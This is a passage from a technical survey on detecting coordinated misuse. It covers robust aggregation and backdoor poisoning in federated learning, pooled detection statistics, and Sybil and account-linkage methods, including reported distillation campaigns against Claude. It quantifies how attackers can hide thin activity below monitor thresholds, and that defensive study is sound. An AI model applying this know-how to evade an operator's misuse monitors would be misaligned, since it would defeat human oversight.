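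It is hard to tell from tests with artificial clients which participants a robust rule harms. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets, using their real divisions among four or six hospitals or regions. The robust rules reduced the influence of whichever honest institution was the most unusual. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest of four hospitals, a Swiss one with 30 training patients, and the median gave it about half of an equal share of influence. In the skin lesion data, it was the largest of six centres, with 53.4% of the images. The median also halved that centre's influence, and the model's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.3% without any attack.

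Centered clipping lowered performance less. When every hospital was honest and all had equal weight, it scored within 0.2 points of the plain average on two datasets and 2.5 points higher on the third.

A robust rule can make an attack more damaging than it would be under plain averaging. When one of four heart hospitals hid a shift of one standard deviation in its updates, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points of accuracy under the median and 0.3 under the plain average. The median is taken from the middle values, and with four hospitals a small shift in one hospital's updates changes which values are in the middle.

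Malkani also found that weighting clients can remove the protection a robust rule provides. Many servers weight each client in proportion to its data, since clients with more data usually send more accurate updates. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the weight, so the weighted median was always that centre's update, and the server ignored the other five. When this centre turned hostile, the attack caused a loss of 25.1 points under the weighted median and 3.8 under the unweighted one. Malkani recommends that servers count clients equally when deciding which updates to keep, and apply weights only afterwards.

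Malkani compared each attack with a control in which the hostile hospital was absent, so these figures isolate attack damage unusually well. When the largest heart hospital attacked, accuracy under the median fell by nearly 19 points. The control showed that the whole loss came from missing that hospital's honest data, so the defence had worked, although it would have looked like a failure without the control.

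### Norm limits and shared backdoors

Hospitals join a federation by contract, but millions of phones join without any vetting. The simplest protection is a norm limit, where the server scales any client update longer than a set value $M$ down to length $M$. Unlike in centered clipping, the server measures this length from zero.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested whether limiting the length (norm) of each client's update prevents backdoors, which make a model fail only on a few chosen inputs. They trained a model to recognize handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, and the backdoor made it read certain writers' sevens as ones. Honest updates mostly had a length below 2. One attacker in every round could install the backdoor under a limit of 10 or 5, but a limit of 3 largely stopped it with almost no loss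 of accuracy on ordinary digits. Alternatively, the server could keep the limit at 5 and add a little random noise to the result.

The arithmetic is the same as for a capped alarm. With 30 clients and a limit of 3, each client can move the model by at most $3/30 = 0.1$ in a round. If a backdoor requires a total change of length 1 and honest updates don't reverse any of it, the adversary needs ten clients in one round or one client in ten rounds. Sun and colleagues assumed that attackers in the same round would share the change equally. Each attacker's share can then stay within the limit even if the whole change would exceed it, so the number of hostile clients matters most. In their experiments, backdoors became much less effective once fewer than 1% of clients were hostile.

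The good result with a limit of 3 may depend on the task. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that limits and noise strong enough to stop its backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. A limit can stop an attack with almost no loss of accuracy only if honest updates are much shorter than the ones the attacker needs.

### Clients that look too much alike

Under a norm limit, an adversary gains influence mainly by adding hostile clients, so it is useful to detect when one actor runs many of them. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, which compares the directions of clients' updates and gives less weight to those that closely resemble each other, because clients working towards the same hidden goal tend to send similar updates. Krum and the median need an honest majority, but FoolsGold worked in the paper's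 tests even when false clients outnumbered honest ones, and it does not require the number of false clients as an input.

The method assumes that honest clients differ from one another. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes two further safeguards, a pardoning step that reduces the number of honest clients the method penalises and a rescaling step that always leaves at least one client with full weight.

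Clipped clustering takes the largest group of similar updates to be honest, whereas FoolsGold treats close similarity as suspicious. Either assumption can be right, depending on how much honest clients differ. Li and colleagues found that when clients had similar data and trained for many steps between rounds, their updates pointed in almost identical directions. FoolsGold could then mistake honest clients for copies. When honest clients differ widely, the largest group of similar updates may well come from the coalition.

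A similarity check also can't detect a lone attacker, because no other worker sends similar messages, and it can flag honest workers by mistake. In one of the standard attacks in the Muon experiments, hostile workers copy an honest worker's messages exactly, so a similarity check would treat that worker as part of the coalition.

### How large a share is realistic

Most of these experiments make a fifth or a quarter of the clients hostile. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, object that Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so one attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. They tested much smaller shares of hostile clients against the plain average. In data poisoning, the attacker can only corrupt a client's training data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client completely and can send any update.

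| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice seems generous, since compromising one client in 10,000 lowered the character model's accuracy by ten points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With a robust rule in place, attacks by 1% of clients mostly lowered accuracy by less than one point, and a plain norm limit protected as well as far more elaborate rules. On CIFAR-10 without any attack, the norm limit did not reduce accuracy, while the median reduced it by 2.4 points and Krum by almost 40. A simple cap on how much data each client may contribute was already highly effective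 against data poisoning.

Assuming that attackers control only a small share of clients is realistic only if clients are hard to create. Li and colleagues report other researchers' counterargument that an attacker can add fake clients running on simulators instead of hacking real phones. In a federation of four or six hospitals, one compromised member is already 25% or 17% of the total. Malkani found that a single hostile hospital lowered the performance of equal-weight averaging by 6.6 to 9.4 points.

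Servers with many clients usually ask only a few of them for updates in each round, so hostile clients can be a majority of those sampled even when they are a minority overall. If 20% of a large population is hostile and the server picks five clients at random, at least three of the five are hostile in about 6% of rounds. In nearly 60 of every 1,000 rounds, then, the attackers would determine the output of a rule that relies on the majority. If only 1% of the population is hostile, this happens about once in 100,000 rounds.

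Malinovsky and colleagues designed a method that survives such rounds. In most rounds, each client sends only the difference between its gradient (the direction in which its error grows fastest) at the new model and at the previous one. The server clips each difference to a length

$$\lambda = \alpha\,\lVert x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}} \rVert,$$

so the cap is proportional to how far the model has just moved. For a smooth model, a short step can change an honest gradient only slightly, so a suitable $\alpha$ leaves honest differences intact. As training settles down and the steps become shorter, the cap shrinks with them. Now and then the server asks a larger group of clients for complete gradients, in order to correct accumulated errors. The convergence proof holds even if the server normally hears from one client at a time and that client is sometimes hostile.

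Clipping can reduce accuracy even when no client is malicious. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) tested the clipping method with 20 honest clients and found that it had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, because clipping distorted the differences unless the limit was carefully tuned. The paper proposes reusing momentum from earlier rounds, which did better in the same test. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, extends the analysis of the clipping method to versions that never need complete gradients, and names realistic Byzantine robustness as future work.

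Practice has changed less than theory. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the plain average was the only aggregation rule used in real applications, and *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) still describes it as the most widely deployed.

### Outliers in training and in alarms

In distributed training, the server's task is to estimate the average of the honest updates. Ignoring a strange update does little harm to the model, and the server can do so without determining whether a fault, an attacker or a hospital with unusual data produced it. The operator of a misuse alarm, however, may be looking for exactly those strange sources, so a rule that discards them before anyone has looked could miss every coalition, even if it works very well for training.

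The two goals overlap in the estimate of normal behaviour. Suppose the operator of the imaginary AI service sets the threshold from 60 days of past totals, and that on 10 of those days a coalition of 200 accounts added two flags each, raising the daily total from about 1,000 to about 1,400. The plain average of the 60 totals is about 1,067 and their standard deviation is about 152. A threshold five standard deviations above the average would be about 1,830, so the coalition could add the same 400 flags every day without triggering the alarm.

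The median of the same totals is about 1,008. A robust measure of spread, based on the median distance from that median, is about 41. These give a threshold of about 1,210, so the coalition would trip the alarm on its first day back. But if it had been active on more than half of the 60 days, the median would have fallen among the days with misuse, and the misuse would have looked normal.

The operator should take this median over days rather than accounts, because on an ordinary day the median and the 10% trimmed mean over accounts are both zero. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same failure in the digit experiment, where robust rules ignored everything rare. Malkani's warning about weights also applies to the baseline. If the operator weights a median over customers by traffic, a customer with more than half of the traffic determines the baseline.

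Whatever a robust rule removes should be inspected separately. In the running example, the cap of 3 removes almost nothing when all is well, so a large removal suggests a problem. The cap removes 497 flags from the broken script and a total of 312 from the 52 accounts with 9 flags each. An analyst still cannot tell a coalition from 52 separate faults by the scores alone, but often can by reading the requests. Under the Poisson assumption, honest accounts would add only about one case to the inspection queue every 26 days.

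Real queues would be longer, and many of the cases would be innocent. The Swiss hospital, for example, was small and unusual, but nothing was wrong with it. It is therefore better to inspect a source that a robust rule discounts before penalizing it, especially since excluding an honest source also does harm, as when leaving out the largest heart hospital lost 19 points. Inspection also misses any colluder who stays within the range of honest variation. The 200 accounts with two flags each never reach the cap, so none would appear in the queue.

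## Finding activity spread thinly over many sources

Only a statistic that pools all the accounts can reveal a coalition like the 200 accounts with two flags each. How much activity a coalition can hide from such a statistic depends on how much honest accounts vary and whether they vary independently or together.

### The square-root law

When accounts vary independently, their variances add up. For $N$ accounts that average 0.1 flags a day, the total has a mean of $0.1N$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1N}$. A threshold five standard deviations above the mean leaves a margin of

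$$M = 5\sqrt{0.1N}.$$

With 10,000 accounts the margin is 158 flags, or 15.8% of the normal total. With a million accounts it is about 1,580 flags, or 1.6% of the total. Pooling more accounts therefore makes it harder for a coalition to hide a given share of the traffic but easier to hide a given amount. For example, a coalition whose activity raises 500 flags a day would trip the alarm at the small service and go unnoticed at the large one.

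Ker gave the first careful statement of this law in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, a 2006 paper on hiding messages in digital photographs. Someone with $N$ photographs hides data in a fraction $r$ of them, filling a fraction $p$ of each one's capacity, so the message takes up a fraction $B = rp$ of the total capacity. An investigator uses a detector to estimate, with some error, how full each photograph is. If the investigator averages the estimates, the message raises the average by $B$, while the random error in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the risk of discovery depends on $B\sqrt{N}$. To keep that risk constant as $N$ grows, $B$ has to fall as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The size of the message is proportional to $BN$, so it can grow only as $\sqrt{N}$.

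Ker tested this on 14,000 photographs from a stock collection. Detection was possible but poor when the message filled 1% of the capacity of 10 photographs, 0.3% of the capacity of 100, or 0.1% of the capacity of 1,000. In all three cases $B\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.03. When $B\sqrt{N}$ was about 0.01, the pooled detectors had no power. This coarse check agrees with the law.

Whether spreading a message thinly helps hide it depends on the pooled statistic. The average depends only on the total, so how the message is split makes no difference. A test that counts how many photographs have a positive estimate is weakest against a message packed into a few of them, because it gives very high and slightly positive estimates the same weight. One vote per account has the same weakness, which is why it hid 1,300 flags a day in the earlier comparison. Ker found that against a likelihood ratio test, it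 is best to spread small messages thinly and concentrate large ones.

Square-root growth also requires scores with a finite variance. The errors of Ker's detector had such heavy tails that the distribution fitted to them did not have a finite variance. When such scores are averaged, the amount an adversary can hide grows roughly as $N^{0.62}$, so a hundredfold increase in sources lets the adversary hide about 17 times as much instead of ten times. Capped scores always have a finite variance, so capping restores square-root growth.

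### Variation that all accounts share

Activity on honest accounts is correlated because the accounts are busier on weekdays, they react to the same news, and a change to the classifier affects them all at once. The Berkeley laboratory had about 486 password logins a day, and Javed and Paxson report a standard deviation of 183. If the logins had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 22.

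Suppose that in the running example all accounts rise and fall together, with a standard deviation of 5% from day to day. If the normal total is $\mu$, the margin becomes

$$M = 5\sqrt{\mu + (0.05\mu)^2}.$$

The first term under the root comes from independent variation and the second from shared variation. The two are equal at 400 flags a day, or 4,000 accounts. Beyond that size, the shared term dominates and the square-root law no longer holds.

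| Accounts | Margin, independent | Share of normal total | Margin, 5% shared | Share of normal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 158 | 15.8% | 296 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 2,550 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,580 | 1.6% | 25,050 | 25% |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 250,000 | 25% |

With a million accounts, the coalition can hide about 25,000 flags a day instead of 1,580, and adding accounts no longer reduces the share it can hide. A large operator therefore gains far more from predicting the shared variation than from pooling more accounts.

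Covert communication is a close parallel from radio engineering, in which a sender tries to transmit without a watcher detecting the transmission. The number of bits that can pass unnoticed grows as the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) let the watcher first subtract everything it can predict about the legitimate signals, and the hidden payload is then proportional to the remaining variance. If this variance changes over time, the sender does best to transmit with more power when it is higher, so a watcher should expect the most hidden activity when its predictions are least accurate.

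In the running example, the operator could remove shared variation by comparing groups of accounts. Suppose that a tenth of the million accounts are new, that new and old accounts rise and fall together, and that the coalition has only new accounts. The operator subtracts one ninth of the old accounts' total from the new accounts' total. The shared variation cancels, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 105 flags, so the margin shrinks from 25,050 flags to about 530. If the two groups drift apart by 1% from day to day, the margin is about 730. The comparison fails if the coalition adds nine flags through old accounts for every flag through new ones, but that requires many old accounts.

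Averaging over time also helps if the shared movement is independent from one day to the next. Averaging over 30 days reduces the margin for the mean daily total from 25,050 flags to about 4,600.

Adding more days or more accounts won't help if the operator is unsure what the normal level is. An operator who cannot tell whether it is 100,000 or 105,000 flags a day can never treat 5,000 extra flags as suspicious. In radio, *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) calls the corresponding limit an SNR wall, a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector cannot be made reliable however long it observes. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) explains that if the watcher is unsure of its own noise level, a sender can hide messages at a constant rate instead of one that falls over time. The paper objects that this result assumes the noise level that is worst for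 the watcher, so it overstates how safely a sender can hide. The objection is relevant to misuse alarms too, because an adversary usually can't choose the noise level either.

Ker had the same problem, caused by a small bias in the detector. The average error was only 0.00018 on the 14,000 photographs, but 0.005 or more on some other kinds of image. On those images, the pooled tests gave false alarms whenever $N$ was large, because a constant bias looks exactly like a message spread evenly over every image. Calibrating the detector on the right kind of image removed the bias. The equivalent for a misuse alarm is to measure the classifier's false flag rate again whenever the classifier or the mix of customers changes.

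### Many weak signals or a few strong ones

As with the sensors' running totals, adding up the scores works well when activity is spread over a large part of the population, and taking the highest score works well when a few sources are conspicuous. Higher criticism works well in many of the cases in between, where the sources responsible are rare and none stands out alone.

The name comes from John Tukey, who told of a young researcher who ran 250 tests and was pleased that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to every level up to a limit. Each source gets a p-value, the probability that an innocent source would score at least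 as high. If $K(\alpha)$ is the number of sources with a p-value of at most $\alpha$, out of $n$, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{0 < \alpha \le 1/2} \frac{K(\alpha) - n\alpha}{\sqrt{n\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

For flag counts, this amounts to asking whether too many accounts have at least one flag, at least two, and so on. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 accounts in the running example each add two flags a day, and that honest flags are independent again:

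| Measure | Normal level | With the coalition | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 1,000 | 1,100 | 3.2 |
| Accounts with 1 or more | 952 | 997 | 1.5 |
| Accounts with 2 or more | 47 | 97 | 7.3 |
| Accounts with 3 or more | 1.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

The plain sum, with its threshold at five standard deviations, would usually miss this coalition. Counting the accounts with two or more flags reveals it clearly, and higher criticism finds that cutoff of two without the operator having to choose it. But higher criticism is no better than the sum when each account adds only one flag. With a threshold of 5, about 160 accounts can do this before its average score reaches the threshold, and the sum allows 158.

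The next table compares the three statistics on a million sources whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An adversary adds the same total each time, about 2,040 standard deviations, but divides it differently among the sources. The entries are approximate chances of detection when each statistic has a 1% chance of a false alarm.

| Sources used | Shift in each | Sum | Maximum | Higher criticism |
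|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 39% | 1% | under 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.04 | 39% | 17% | over 70% |
| 400 | 5.09 | 39% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Donoho and Jin simulated the middle case. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), repeats the simulation with a shift of 2 and reports that the scores with and without the signal were well separated. An operator who doesn't know how the adversary will divide its activity can run both the sum and higher criticism, but each then needs a slightly higher threshold.

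Donoho and Jin also describe exactly where detection becomes possible as $n$ grows. Let $n^{-\beta}$ be the share of sources with a signal, with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, and let the shift in each be $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$. The detection boundary is

$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

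As the number of sources grows, every test becomes no better than guessing if $r$ is below $\rho(\beta)$, while higher criticism detects the signal almost without error if $r$ is above it. Higher criticism doesn't require the operator to know $\beta$ or $r$. The maximum has the detection boundary $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ over the whole range of $\beta$, so it matches higher criticism only for the rarest signals. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails over the whole range.

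For 100 guilty sources in a million, $\beta$ is 2/3 and the boundary is $r = 1/6$, which is a shift of 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 2.22 for the maximum. With 10 guilty sources, the shift is 3.11 for both.

These figures describe a limit that real systems may never approach. Donoho and Jin give an example with $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$, where, in theory, detection eventually succeeds as the number of sources grows. With a million sources, the most informative level has an average score of 1.64, but chance alone typically produces a maximum of about 2.29. The average score would still be below the maximum typically produced by chance with ten billion sources.

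A single noisy source can move an uncapped sum by any amount and can set the maximum by itself. It can also dominate the score in the original version of higher criticism, if it produces the smallest p-value. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a modified version that ignores levels below $1/n$, so that one source adds at most about 1 to the score, whatever it reports. The change also allows a much lower threshold when all sources are honest. To keep false alarms to 1 in 1,000, the original version needs a threshold of about 30 and the modified one about 5.

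This protection is weaker than the capped sum's. In the running example, chance produces only 1.5 accounts a day with three or more flags, and eight such accounts exceed a threshold of 5. Seven broken scripts would therefore trip the alarm on most days, whereas the capped sum tolerates 52 noisy accounts. However, the 52 accounts that hid 468 flags from the capped sum would easily exceed the threshold here. Because the expected number is small, chance alarms are also more frequent than a normal distribution would predict, at about one every 13 years.

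Higher criticism needs accurate p-values, which are hard to get when nobody knows the distribution of honest scores. According to Donoho and Jin's review, researchers in disease surveillance compare each district's case count with its own history. If $d$ of the last $T$ counts were higher than the current one, the p-value is $(d+1)/(T+1)$. With a year of daily counts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/366, which is too coarse for the running example, where three flags have a p-value of about 0.00015.

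Shared variation is a problem here too, though less so at the rare levels. If the flag rate rises by 5% in each of a million accounts, the number with at least one flag rises by about 15 standard deviations, enough to trigger any sensible alarm, while the number with at least three rises by only 1.9. *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008) finds that strong dependence can change the statistic dramatically, and that detectors based on differences between observations sometimes do better.

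Correlated noise makes detection easier if the operator knows how it is correlated. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that detection is hardest when the noise is independent. In the extreme case where every source has exactly the same noise, the operator can subtract it and see any source that differs. This works for a coalition that uses a few accounts, but not for one that raises activity equally in every account, because subtraction removes the coalition's activity along with the noise.

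### A detector of distributed password guessing

Javed and Paxson built one of the few pooled detectors with a long track record on real data. Their login records from the Berkeley laboratory ran from January 2005 to December 2012 and covered 2,243 servers, 4,364 users and 12.9 million login attempts from about 154,000 remote machines. They kept only the attempts that used login methods vulnerable to password guessing, about half of the total.

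The detector first discards obvious attackers, meaning any remote machine that fails to log in to one server at least 20 times in an hour without a single success. This step removed 7,476 machines. The detector then divides the remaining login attempts into blocks of 100 and counts the failures in each. Using blocks instead of days removes the effect of large daily swings in traffic, and it speeds up detection because a fast attack fills blocks quickly.

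A normal block has about seven failures. Javed and Paxson wanted to detect ten extra failures per block, so they used a CUSUM that adds the number of failures minus 12 after each block and fires above 20. Their model of honest failures gives these average waiting times:

| Threshold | Blocks until a false alarm | Blocks until detection of ten extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
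| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

They describe the threshold of 20 as giving two false alarms a year, or 16 over the eight years. But at the laboratory's usual five blocks a day, 3,720 blocks last about two years, which implies only about four false alarms in that period. When they ran the detector on data with the attackers removed, it gave 12 false alarms. Honest failures were apparently still more irregular than in the model.

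One careless user could rarely trip this alarm. People seldom fail more than ten times before they log in, and ten extra failures in one block add only about 5 to the running total, a quarter of the threshold. One machine would have to add 26 failures to trip the alarm within a single normal block. A broken script could do that if it was too slow, or spread over too many servers, for the initial filter to catch. Javed and Paxson therefore recalculated each alarm without the machine that had the most failures. This saves reviewers time, but it would also discard the alarm from a coalition that did most of its guessing from one machine.

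Once an alarm survives, the detector has to identify the machines that took part. It first excludes every pair of machine and username that has logged in successfully before, since that user has no need to guess the password. It also excludes a machine that once logged in under a username only one character different, which suggests a typing error. Working partly by hand, Javed and Paxson then looked among the remaining machines for groups that tried the same servers or the same usernames, reasoning that machines working for one attacker share a list of targets. They point out that any rule able to identify these machines with confidence could probably have caught them individually, without an aggregate alarm.

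The detector flagged 99 periods as attacks, and nine were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real attacks, the attacking machines shared a set of target servers, and in 25 they all tried the administrator account "root". The other three had no clear pattern. Javed and Paxson combined the 90 periods into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines, and found that they had wrongly flagged only 37 harmless machines. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed one of them.

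A simpler alarm that added up each machine's attempts across the whole network would have found many of these campaigns. Each machine averaged only about two attempts an hour on any one server, but many tried dozens of servers at once. This alarm would still have missed at least three campaigns. In one, in September 2008, 88 machines tried six usernames, all valid at the laboratory, and each machine made about nine attempts an hour.

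Nobody knows how many campaigns the detector missed, because the laboratory had no independent record of most attacks. At the detector's settings, the running total climbs steadily only when there are more than five extra failures per block, or about 25 a day, so an attacker who stayed well below that rate could have continued undetected for a long time. Ten guesses a day would add up to about 29,000 over eight years.

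## Counting actors instead of accounts

In the running example, the cap of 3 keeps any 52 noisy accounts from tripping the alarm. But a single actor, whether a person or an organisation, can open 53 accounts. When accounts are easy to get, no practical cap makes an alarm hard to stage. A cap per account limits an actor only if accounts are hard to get, or if the operator has linkage, meaning evidence that several accounts belong to one actor.

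### Why false identities are hard to prevent

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer can tell whether two unfamiliar identities on a network belong to different participants. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, the only direct proof is that they do something together that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. An adversary with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass for 100 participants. If the tests happen one after another, the adversary can pass for any number of participants, because it can solve a puzzle for one identity and then use the same computer for the next.

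Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, because an adversary with enough identities to meet the voucher requirement can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur also shows that if a system tolerates a share $\varphi$ of bad identities and each bad actor can present $g$ of them, it tolerates only a share $\varphi/g$ of bad actors. For example, a vote that tolerates 40% hostile accounts tolerates only 4% hostile actors if each runs ten accounts.

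A company that sells access to an AI model is better placed than a network of strangers to tell customers apart, since it can act as the identity authority itself. In practice, it relies mostly on card issuers, phone companies and email providers to do this. Douceur warned that such assurance can vanish when the other party changes its rules for unrelated reasons. For example, virtual payment cards let one customer hold many card numbers. Customers also sign up one at a time, and Douceur found no limit on false identities in that case.

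### Networks of thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives figures on how large such networks get. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly and legitimately do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do it with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access in China. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account over the full length of the campaigns. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

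*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic made accusations against Alibaba. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives a much higher total for Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and adds figures for other companies. The last column of the table divides each total evenly among accounts and days.

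| Accused company and period | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June (June letter) | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 860 |
| Moonshot AI, ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 13 |

None of these averages would have exceeded a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account per day. A limit of 100 would have caught Zhipu and Alibaba's peak traffic, but it could also catch a developer whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests in a working day. Alibaba could still have kept its peak traffic under that limit by spreading it across 30,000 accounts, not many more than one reseller network already had. Moonshot's accounts averaged six exchanges a day, fewer than many ordinary users. Checking the content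 of single requests would not have helped much either. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

The averages are rough. Zhipu rotated through its accounts, so each was probably busier than the average suggests on the days it was in use. The figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. The June letter gives a total of more than 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes two main pools and gives a size only for the first, at nearly 5,000.

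Anthropic, the accuser, supplied all these numbers and used the February ones to argue for export controls on chips. The three companies accused in February did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic's September report accuses SenseTime itself of buying harvested transcripts. When the US government made a similar accusation against Moonshot in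 July, China rejected it and said that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

### Evidence that links accounts

The most direct evidence that one actor controls two accounts is something they share, such as a payment card, an IP address or a device. Anthropic linked the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek by their shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several types. *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (@Scale, 2016) describes how LinkedIn first groups accounts that share one or more characteristics and then classifies each group as benign or malicious, since a single fake account may look genuine.

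Linkage has a severe base-rate problem because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. The running example has 10,000 accounts and therefore about 50 million pairs. A coalition of 50 accounts contains 1,225 of those pairs, or about one in 41,000. If a test links one innocent pair in 10,000, it produces about 5,000 false links, or about four for every true one.

False links do more damage when the operator treats links as transitive, so that A and C belong together if both are linked to B. At one false link per million pairs, the 10,000 accounts have about 50 false links, which mostly join isolated pairs. At two per 10,000, each account has two false links on average, and the theory of random graphs predicts that about 80% of all accounts merge into a single group. An operator with a million accounts would reach the same point at two false links per million pairs.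 (This assumes that false links fall at random. Real ones tend to cluster around shared offices and networks, which produces fewer but denser mistakes.)

### Accounts that act together

An adversary can give every account its own card and address, but making each one behave differently is harder. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to link accounts by the timing of their actions. Cao, Yang and colleagues reasoned that an attacker has a limited number of machines and must meet paying customers' deadlines, so its accounts end up doing the same things at about the same time. Similarity checks on training clients use much the same idea.

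SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and an object, which may be the IP address the user came from or the page the user liked. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. If $A_i$ is the set of actions by account $i$ over a week, the similarity of two accounts is

$$\frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|},$$

where the intersection contains the matched actions. If one account has ten actions, another has eight, and six of them match, the similarity is $6/(10+8-6) = 0.5$. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold, which Facebook keeps secret, and treats each connected set of accounts as a group.

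In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram involving more than two million accounts. In each application where Facebook could make the comparison, its existing defences had missed at least 70% of these accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that 99.0% to 100% of the sampled accounts were malicious, depending on the application. This precision is excellent, but across so many accounts it still implies that about 9,000 were wrongly flagged that month. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts the system missed.

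The timing was essential because a shared IP address was often poor evidence of a shared owner. Some addresses served more than 100,000 Facebook users in a day. The two million malicious accounts used about 1.2 million addresses, an average of fewer than two accounts per address.

Cao and colleagues also claim that SynchroTrap limits what an attacker can do with an unlimited number of accounts. If the week contains $w$ matching windows, they show that fewer than

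$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}$$

accounts can act on one object without detection. With windows of one hour, $w$ is 168 and the limit is about $2 \times 10^{49}$ accounts, so this bound offers no protection in practice. What actually constrains an attacker is the expense of more addresses and slower campaigns.

To avoid false accusations, Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts. The same minimum would miss the coalition of 50 in the running example. Timing would also be less informative for AI services than it was for Facebook, because many honest customers run programs on the hour. Thousands of unrelated customers may also use the same software, which sends nearly identical prompts.

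### Limits on links instead of accounts

The operator can also limit something that the adversary can't easily multiply, without identifying which accounts are false. SumUp, the system presented in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* by Tran, Min and colleagues, does this with friendships. It collects votes on articles or videos over a network in which each link requires the consent of both users. An attacker can create any number of false accounts and link them to each other, but has to persuade honest users to link to them. The links from honest users to the attacker's accounts are called attack edges.

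SumUp treats every link as a pipe that can carry one vote towards a trusted collector. If a thousand false accounts sit behind five attack edges, only five of their votes get through. With pipes of equal size, honest votes would also get stuck near the collector, where many paths meet. SumUp therefore widens the pipes close to the collector and leaves those further out at one vote each. If $n$ is the number of users and $C$ the number of votes the system is set up to collect, the expected number of false votes per attack edge is

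$$1 + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\log C\right),$$

which is close to one when only a small share of users vote. The proof assumes that attack edges fall at random places in a well-connected network. A collector who happens to be near an attack edge, where the pipes are wide, may receive far more false votes.

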